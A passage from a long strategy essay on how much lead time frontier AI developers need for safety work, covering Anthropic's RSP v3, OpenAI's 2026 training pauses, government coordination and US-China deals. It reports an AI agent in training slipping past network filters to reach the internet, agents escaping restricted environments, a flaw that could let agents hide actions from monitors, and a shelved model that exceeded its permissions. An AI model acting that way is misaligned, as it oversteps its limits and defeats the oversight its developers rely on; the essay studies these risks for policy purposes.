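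GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. This is a serious flaw in any policy that relies on a company to assess its own models. Weakening the promise reduces the incentive, but so would having somebody else do the assessment.

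One of the people who pushed for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter in another discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that if the promise had depended on other companies all along, the policy could have said so directly. The commenter's argument is stronger, because warning that a promise might be revised is very different from making the promise conditional.

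The new policy does commit Anthropic to giving up some of its lead. The commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

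This is close to Plan C, but Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or "soon". With a six-month lead, it is committed to a pause of at most three months if it considers a three-month lead significant, and to almost no pause if it considers only six months significant. Anthropic also needs clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitment applies, and its default when the evidence is unclear is to continue development.

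Two other commitments apply when companies are close together. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the risk is contained, it will delay its own work as needed to match their safety. One such competitor that can't show this is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

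After readers found the February version unclear, Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. This leaves the decision to its managers, so competitors and safety researchers can't rely on a pause as they could if Anthropic had promised one.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided which kinds of work could safely resume.

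On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's own safety framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

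The longest interruptions were to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this training for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

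OpenAI says the pause didn't halt all research, and a good deal of work continued. The company ran smaller training runs to study how its models behaved, and some training and testing of Astra met the new security rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so safety researchers probably lost less time than their colleagues.

OpenAI used the time mainly to isolate its models better and monitor more of what they did. It also extended its alignment training to more stages of the process. The monitoring continues to require extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of the amount used by the work it monitors. OpenAI accepted this overhead for safety without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although it is far smaller than the doubled running costs that Hobbhahn would accept.

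Competitors kept releasing models. Grok 4.6 came out on August 12 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 (*GPT-6 Astra*), less than a week after restarting its largest run.

Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations that summer and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This pause was also partial, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement, which suggests that the pause did little to delay its products.

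### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in training found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the internet.

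OpenAI stopped that training run and decided not to resume training the model, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming the repair and testing the system further.

OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1. METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed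 the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the eleven days from the incident on September 20. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to September 25, so the full pause would have lasted only about six days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon during that time, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 three days before OpenAI widened its pause.

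OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. OpenAI gave up a product but probably little of its lead, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model to reach the "High" level for speeding up the development of new AI.

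### How far these pauses are from a planned one

Under the 2013 model, a leader with almost no lead takes almost no safety precautions. The public gap between the leading companies was a matter of weeks, so OpenAI should hardly have paused at all. One likely explanation for the pause is that another attack would have harmed OpenAI in particular, through lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. The risk of such harm gives a company a selfish reason to repair a system that attacks other people's computers, whether or not the company is ahead. *To regulate or not* includes this kind of private harm, unlike the 2013 model.

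That reason is weaker for the risks a planned pause is meant to reduce. If misaligned AI took control from everyone, OpenAI would suffer no more than its competitors, and until then it might face no lawsuits or angry customers. Managers would have to pause because of a danger that hadn't yet harmed anyone, and explain the delay to investors while a competitor released new models.

The pauses were also short. The two weeks in summer and eleven days in September add up to 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month pause, and much of OpenAI's research continued during the summer pause. At the recent pace of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about half a point in two weeks, far too little to show up reliably. In four months they rise nearly five points, enough to move a leading company behind its closest competitor.

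OpenAI could also tell fairly easily when to resume. It had to close particular gaps in its security, and it could send AI agents to look for more. No comparable test shows whether a model would remain trustworthy after a handoff. A company that waits for evidence as clear as a repaired network filter might never resume, and one that accepts weaker evidence will find it easier to end its pause early when a competitor gets close.

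These pauses still show that OpenAI can interrupt its most valuable training, give safety work priority on its secure systems, and abandon a model it had already started to train. The company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Each pause makes the next one easier to organise and gives the company practice it would otherwise have to get during a much more important pause.

Anthropic may face a harder test of its willingness to stop. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold its policy uses to define a highly capable model. Its commitment to give up part of a lead therefore depends mainly on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra uses a different standard, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI is equally close, but it makes clear evidence that OpenAI isn't close hard to find. Anthropic can probably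 continue without breaking its promise, even if it is several months ahead.

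## The political conditions outside the project

A company that won't pause alone might pause if the law made its competitors pause too. Governments can also lengthen the company's lead by slowing foreign competitors or protecting it from spies. But they can waste that lead, for example by taking over the project in the middle of its safety work.

### Making the lead last longer

Security is probably the least controversial help a government can offer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. Intelligence agencies could also tell a company how far behind a foreign competitor is, although Ellsberg's missile estimates show how wrong such information can be.

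Export controls slow foreign competitors by limiting the chips they can use. On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

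If a Chinese developer is six months behind and a shortage of chips cuts its pace by a quarter, it will need eight months to reach the frontrunner's current level. But the two extra months don't help a company whose nearest competitor is American. Gaining them also causes political friction. China threatened countermeasures against the November rule in the same week that the two governments met to discuss the risks of AI.

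A law that makes every company wait can slow AI development without shrinking the leader's lead. Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier help develop future models, except in safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. A company that trained three such models a year and waited 90 days each time could lose up to nine months of progress a year, which is more than most leads. If its competitors had to wait too, they would lose the same amount and it would keep its lead.

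The loss would be at most nine months, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. It would get closer to that limit as companies relied more on their newest models. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If the loss were at its maximum and Chinese developers kept up the old pace, that lead would be gone in 8 to 16 months.

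### How politics can destroy a lead

Asking the follower to pause as well would be the simplest way to get more time, but it could be illegal in the United States. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Amodei published an essay calling for this and his competitors publicly supported it the same day. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

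Lawyers draw a similar distinction. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) cites the law firm Vinson & Elkins, which considers joint safety tests and sharing threat information lawful. A pact between competitors to produce less is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Until the court decides the case, a frontrunner takes a legal risk by negotiating a joint pause. Amodei had asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least to allow them.

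A government could also take over the leading project. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. By claiming most of the country's AI chips, the government might effectively ban large training runs outside its own project without nationalising any company. Experts dispute whether it could do this without Congress or the courts. If the takeover came during a four-month pause, new managers might spend weeks of it learning how the project works, and they might not be bound by any veto the company had given its safety researchers.

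The new managers might not want a pause. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. In November 2026, President Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". (He calls AI "SI", for superintelligence.) The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him adding that the technology's "bad elements" need careful management. He didn't order companies to speed up, but a company that wants his help to slow down can't count on getting it.

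### How much time each arrangement gives

A company acting alone needs hardly anyone's consent and gets the least time:

| Who slows down | Time this could give | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Weeks to months | Its management |
| All American developers, perhaps in one project | 6 to 12 months, or 1 to 3 years if the government lengthens the lead | The US government, probably including Congress |
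| The United States and China | A couple of years | Both governments |
| Nearly every country | Ten years or more | Both governments and most others |

Amodei estimates the lead over China at 6 to 12 months, and the range of 1 to 3 years comes from Greenblatt's Plan B. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They expect that if China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country would catch up in a couple of years.

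These are estimates of how long it takes others to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence. If superintelligence is several years away, a country that catches up isn't an immediate danger, and a pause could last longer than the table suggests.

### One American project

A single national project could use the whole lead over China without worrying about American competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make such a project safer, but doesn't say whether the United States should create one.

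The most important condition is a board of technical experts with binding legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what the AI systems are allowed to do. OpenAI, by contrast, has not made clear whether its own safety committee has power over anything besides releases. The project would also need a safety case before each new stage of development, and both its leaders and its technical staff could call an emergency pause.

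Technical teams would report to the board regularly, for example every quarter. They would also report whenever the computing power used for a model, adjusted for better methods, had grown by a set factor, or a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. The reporting thresholds would be well below those for a pause, to give the board time to prepare.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. But a fast channel is useless if the people with the information don't think it is urgent, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026. She therefore also wants a formal way for staff to dissent. The project would have to resolve each complaint, and someone else could argue the case to keep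 the complainant anonymous.

The other features include internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and limits on how much of the research AI can automate. Another group would follow foreign AI projects and prepare for crises such as the theft of model weights. The project would also develop technology for verifying compliance with an international agreement, in case the country later wanted one.

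Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to remain willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they can't do it safely. This may be the hardest of her recommendations to follow. A government that had taken over an industry to beat China would find it embarrassing to stop, and even the Manhattan Project didn't stop when Germany surrendered.

China might also respond by going faster. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that if the United States races for a decisive lead, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a suicide race because both countries lose if either builds AI that nobody can control. If the American project led China's developers to work 25 percent faster, an eight-month lead would shrink to 6.4 months, and those developers would probably be less careful.

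One of Tegmark's readers pointed out that the disagreement depends on which danger is greater, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule much more could accept most of Tegmark's reasoning and still want the United States to race.

### A deal to slow down

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. This would be a strange slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy still roughly doubles every year and that only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

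Under the deal, each government can see how the other country uses its computing power. Each can also destroy the other's AI chips, but only if it is willing to lose its own in return. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in Axios' *First look* that companies have to be open about everything except their models' weights. A frontrunner acting alone could never be so open without losing its lead, but under the deal it wouldn't need a lead to get time for safety work.

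*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before the two sides destroy each other's chips. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it because safety cases rely on studying a model before anyone uses it, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and make threats, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

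The critic argues that countries sign agreements so that they don't have to settle disputes like this. The threat of destroying chips is also less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts could disagree for months about whether an AI project is dangerous. A government might use the threat for economic reasons if its own economy depended less on AI chips than the other country's.

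One of the scenario's authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one, and that even their loosely structured deal would be much better than the current race. They may be right, but that doesn't make the deal easier to get signed, because officials in Beijing or Washington would have to accept a definite new vulnerability to their main rival in exchange for protection from a danger they may not believe in.

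The critic also doubts that China would feel a need for such a deal, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and ahead in many other technologies. The author replies that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so the United States should become more interested if China catches up. But a deal requires both countries to be worried at the same time.

### A halt instead of a slowdown

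Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They propose an international agreement in which the United States and China would take the lead and bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to permitted AI or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

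The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is a quarter of what DeepSeek needed for R1 and about 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would stay unregulated. People could keep using existing AI.

The governments would enforce these limits mainly through the chips, which are expensive, come from few suppliers and are needed in large numbers. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many companies and universities with no interest in superintelligence. The governments would also ban some research on better training methods, because such methods could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one is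 now.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They think the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it today, but that it could become less effective if countries wait for more political will, because AI may advance in the meantime.

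Better training methods are a problem for both plans. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* expected researchers to find a method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and wanted to stop them from sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both knew the method but nobody else did. Either government could then secretly break the deal.

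Some critics object that agreements like these tend to break down in wargames, where people play the governments and companies in an imagined crisis. Wargames are fairly weak evidence because they squeeze years into a day or two and players lose nothing real when a deal fails. But a real agreement could also fail, for example if one side discovered a secret project or had a new leader who disliked the deal.

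A deal that fails after three years would still have given researchers much more time than any company's lead. What happens after it fails depends partly on how many chips there are. In *AI 2040*, countries keep building data centres but hold back better training methods, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power. One reader would rather limit the supply of chips and let methods improve, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

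Tegmark suggests a route that requires less trust. Each country would adopt its own safety standards for AI to protect its own people, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to show that they can control AGI before going ahead with it. Countries with similar standards could later coordinate them and put pressure on the rest. This route needs no treaty at the start, but a government that expects its rival to race could still decide that its own standards would slow it down too much.

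### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in Clark, *Import AI 467*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

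Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed slowing capability progress to gain perhaps a year or two. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments would seek worldwide coordination, especially with China.

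Most of the progress so far has been on the first step. METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has chosen four organisations to examine its models and safeguards. This gives outsiders better information but no more time. On September 29, the leading companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. *Legal 500* notes that the accord doesn't protect them from antitrust lawsuits.

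By November 30, there were still no new laws. That day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. The other principles cover outside evaluators, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and safety standards that companies must meet before making their models more capable. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next major training run by at least six weeks.

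OpenAI's leaders replied within hours, proposing shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each limit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

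Others think the plan is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei says a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

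The United States and China have agreed mostly to talk. In September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

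Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic safety rules, but it isn't clear what the rules would require. They could meet again in December, at a summit in Miami.

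None of these commitments limits how fast either country can develop AI. The warning channel could still help, since a government that hears about a serious accident in the other country has good reason to check its own projects. Shared testing methods could make it easier for each country to adopt the other's safe designs. But verifying a slowdown requires detailed information about chips and training runs, far more than the two governments have agreed to share.

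### After the pause

A company could finish the pause with a safe design and two months of its lead left. It would still need its competitors to adopt the design voluntarily, a government to require it, or a way to stay far ahead.

The safety cost largely decides which of these is realistic. If a safe system takes a share c more time to develop than a dangerous one, and a follower ignores safety, the frontrunner's reserve lasts for:

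time until the follower catches up = reserve × (1 + c) ÷ c

| Extra time for the safe design | How long a two-month reserve lasts |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 17 years |
| 10% | 22 months |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 100% | 4 months |

If the safe design adds 1 percent to development time, most competitors would probably adopt it, because avoiding a single serious accident or lawsuit could be worth more than the delay. The frontrunner could also stay ahead for a long time. At Karnofsky's fairly lucky figure of 10 percent, it has almost two years to persuade governments to require the design, which is enough time to pass a law, though perhaps not to negotiate a treaty. If the design doubles development time, the frontrunner has four months, and anyone who secretly broke a rule requiring it would advance twice as fast as those who obeyed.

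Even if a safe design costs little to adopt, a law may be needed to get every competitor to use it. If each of ten competitors independently has a 95 percent chance of adopting the design, the chance that all of them do is only about 60 percent. A law could target the few that refuse, and it would be easier to pass if most of the industry already met its requirements.

Sacks's objection matters because a cost that is small for the frontrunner can be prohibitive for others. Safety tests that cost $50 million add 1 percent to a $5 billion project but 50 percent to a $100 million one. A regulator could exempt small developers, but some of their models may also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download and modify them. It would be better for the frontrunner to publish its tests and tools so that smaller companies don't have to pay to develop their own.

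Anthropic hopes to spread good practices through what it calls a "race to the top". thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on how this works. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy for recruits to see. thezvi adds that a company could do the same from second place, so this isn't a good reason to race for first.

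### The danger of a small group with a decisive lead

If the safe design is expensive and nobody will require it, the frontrunner may have to become powerful enough to stop everyone else. That would be dangerous even if its AI systems did exactly what their developers wanted. People who seize power today need the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and employees, any of whom can refuse. If obedient AI systems did that work, a handful of managers could seize power with almost no one else's help. Takeover risk covers only misaligned AI, so it leaves out this danger, which success in alignment could make worse.

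Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to plan from the beginning how to use its advantage without violence, leave other countries their sovereignty and avoid provoking an attack. She accepts that this may be impossible, in which case she thinks the project should concentrate on diplomacy. She also recommends protecting whistleblowers and preparing for an attempt by insiders to seize the project.

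*AI 2040* instead tries to keep anyone from getting a decisive lead by spreading advanced AI across more companies and countries. It would also limit how much better a company's internal models can be than the ones it offers the public. Its critic likes that idea but worries that the governments enforcing the deal would become too powerful. Those governments could read almost everything that people and businesses ask AI systems to do. The deal would cap computing power that has even a partial guarantee of privacy at about a thousandth of the limit for computing power that has none.

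The scenario's author replied that the deal could still work with much more privacy, and that surveillance would probably be worse if a single company or government controlled the most advanced AI. A more pessimistic commenter argued that every plan to spread power widely has a very similar version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would have every reason to choose that version. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, similarly objected that Amodei's proposals cover how to make AI trustworthy at length but don't cover the officials who could shut it down.

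Many of the best checks on a frontrunner's power also shorten its lead. A company that publishes its training methods or helps other companies build equally good systems can't dominate them, but they would soon overtake it if it paused. Countries that have agreed to slow down can accept these checks much more easily than a company acting alone.

A lone company could still let outside evaluators check that its AI systems have no secret loyalty to its managers, and require several independent people to approve any change to the systems' goals. It should set up these checks before the handoff, while its managers still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

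## Estimates of how much lead is enough

Several AI strategists have estimated how much lead a careful project would need, and their estimates range from months to more than a decade. Much of this range comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is. But the strategists also count from different starting points and accept different levels of risk at the end of the lead, so some of their estimates are further apart, or closer together, than they look.

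### The stated figures

Greenblatt puts the takeover risk at 7 percent under Plan A, where governments cooperate and give safety work about ten years, and at 75 percent under Plan E, where almost nobody makes an effort on safety. Time explains only part of the difference, because Plan A also comes with much more investment in safety and a slower transition. A company under Plan E could have a nine-month lead and use none of it for safety work.

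Even if time did explain the whole difference, these two figures wouldn't tell us what a few months are worth. Suppose that Plan E amounts to one month of safety work and Plan A to 120 months. We can then ask how much a project lowers the risk by doing three months of work instead of one:

if every month helps equally: 68 × 2 ÷ 119 ≈ 1 point

if every doubling of the time helps equally: 68 × log 3 ÷ log 120 ≈ 16 points

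Both calculations fit Greenblatt's figures for the two extremes, but a short pause looks almost pointless under the first and very worthwhile for its length under the second.

Soares and Yudkowsky want a safety-minded project to be more than a year ahead when it reaches AGI, counting the ideas and methods it has kept unpublished. According to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, this is one of several conditions. The project must also keep its secrets, and it has probably spent the preceding years steering towards kinds of AI that are easier to align. Its engineering standards should be closer to NASA's than to those of today's AI companies. Soares and Yudkowsky think anyone who tries to align systems as opaque as current ones will very likely fail. A company with a two-year lead could therefore still have poor prospects in their view.

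Greenblatt, the critic who answered Bowman's checklist with a smaller target, asked for more than three years. But he counted them from a much later point, after people had built the trustworthy, expert-level AI systems he was aiming for. Those systems would use the time to work out what to do next, which might include looking for more time. He hoped for something like 5 to 10 years for the whole dangerous period. When another researcher asked how he would make the first systems trustworthy, he admitted that he had no amazing proposals and that the main plan was a huge amount of research by AI.

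Redwood Research later guessed that AI systems could probably manage with a one-month lead after a good handoff. That guess is about what might be enough in a hurry, whereas his three years are a target for a world with time to spare, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. If Redwood's guess is right, most of the difficulty comes before the handoff, and a company can use most of its lead then.

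In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that a few months are probably not enough and that alignment will probably take more than a year. His estimate includes every delay on the way to superintelligence. He expects developers to have to stop several times, and perhaps to repeat some training runs with a different design. Four three-month stops would add up to a year, and a three-month lead would cover only one of them.

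He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if people did all the research themselves. He is more hopeful if people first build honest, human-level AI researchers. He finds it plausible that a billion of them, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could solve the problem in a few years. He therefore thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he doesn't expect people to get that time on the present course. His median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

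Kokotajlo also gives about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China carry out the ten-year slowdown in *AI 2040*. This is twice Greenblatt's figure for Plan A, although a total catastrophe could include more than a takeover by misaligned AI. Kokotajlo compares the risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, in which one bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death. He still recommends the slowdown because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

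A lead that is "enough" in this sense would be far too short for someone who wanted a risk below 1 percent. This is easy to overlook. One safety researcher presented a plan that might leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover, and later wrote that he had forgotten how terrible such a risk is. His own estimate used to be far higher, so 10 to 20 percent had come to feel low.

### A curve instead of a single figure

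Thomas Larsen, who wrote the Plan C roadmap with Greenblatt, has suggested plotting the probability that alignment succeeds against the years of lead that people use during takeoff. "More than a year" is just the point on this curve where somebody starts to find the odds acceptable. The slope over the first three months is more useful to a team with a three-month lead.

The curve could have very different shapes. These figures are invented, and they all start from a 30 percent chance of success without a pause:

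| Lead spent on safety | Steep early gains | Threshold after years | Nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 months | 45% | 31% | 30% |
| 1 year | 60% | 35% | 31% |
| 3 years | 70% | 65% | 32% |
| 10 years | 75% | 85% | 35% |

The first part of a lead improves safety the most if much of the danger comes from problems that people know how to fix but would leave unfixed in a hurry. One participant in an online debate guessed that ordinary machine-learning research could cut the takeover risk from 50 percent to 5 percent without deep new theory. This would take a huge amount of research, done very well and at the right time, but much of it should be easier once powerful AI systems exist to experiment on. If AI can do enough of that work in three months, the team should use nearly all of its lead for safety work, starting with the most basic safeguards.

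A threshold is more likely if a partial solution is worth little, or if the only good solutions take years. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives the example of running copies of human brains on computers so that people can keep up with AI without having to trust its judgement. It estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take 3 to 5 years even with powerful AI systems and possibly trillions of dollars. That makes it almost hopeless for a company in Plan C.

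On this curve, the team with three months raises its chance of success by one percentage point through its own safety research. It would do better to use its AI systems to get more time, for example by demonstrating the danger to governments or by developing the technology to verify an international slowdown. If this turned three months into three years, the chance of success would rise from 31 to 65 percent.

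Some people think the lead needed is extremely long. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter suggested that we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The commenter wanted to make people much more intelligent first and let them decide how to proceed. Kokotajlo replied that raising intelligence that much across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years. He thought it very unlikely even within 60 years, and even if a global ban held back AI for a century.

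Any arrangement could fail before AI reaches a late threshold. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone defending the scenario's modelling estimated a chance of around 50 percent that its deal would break down or seriously weaken before AI surpassed top human experts, or before 2040. A critic there thought the slowdown would fail for a different reason, because he expected millions of AI systems as good as top human experts to produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules were.

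A nearly flat curve can show a high or a low chance of success. Someone who finds alignment easy expects success without a pause, and someone who thinks current methods can never work expects failure even after ten years. Both would tell the three-month team that its pause hardly matters, but the first would tell it to carry on and the second would tell it to stop for good. Another commenter on *AI 2040* is close to the second position. He gives a 98 percent chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control if AI companies continue in anything like their present way, and he doesn't think complicated regulation would lower that chance much.

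Larsen expects the chance of success to rise substantially as the lead grows from nothing to years or decades. He said that he and his colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers they most respect about how that chance changes with the length of the lead, but no results seem to have appeared yet. Even a small survey would be useful if each person gave estimates for several lengths of lead. It's hard to compare one person's figure for six months with someone else's figure for ten years, because the difference may come from other disagreements rather than from the extra time.

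People who believe in a threshold usually don't know where it is, which makes a short lead more valuable than the threshold column suggests. Suppose the necessary work is equally likely to take two months, six months, two years, ten years or more than ten years. A project that spends three months on safety then has a 20 percent chance of finishing. The chance rises to 40 percent with nine months, 60 percent with three years and 80 percent with just over ten years. The project either finishes or it doesn't, but a longer lead makes finishing more likely.

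Kokotajlo qualifies his claim with "probably," so he can think three months are unlikely to be enough and still want a company to use them. Calling three months worthless requires being nearly certain that the work takes longer and that unfinished work wouldn't lower the risk.

### The case that no short lead can be enough

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer to the question "Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?" with "No."

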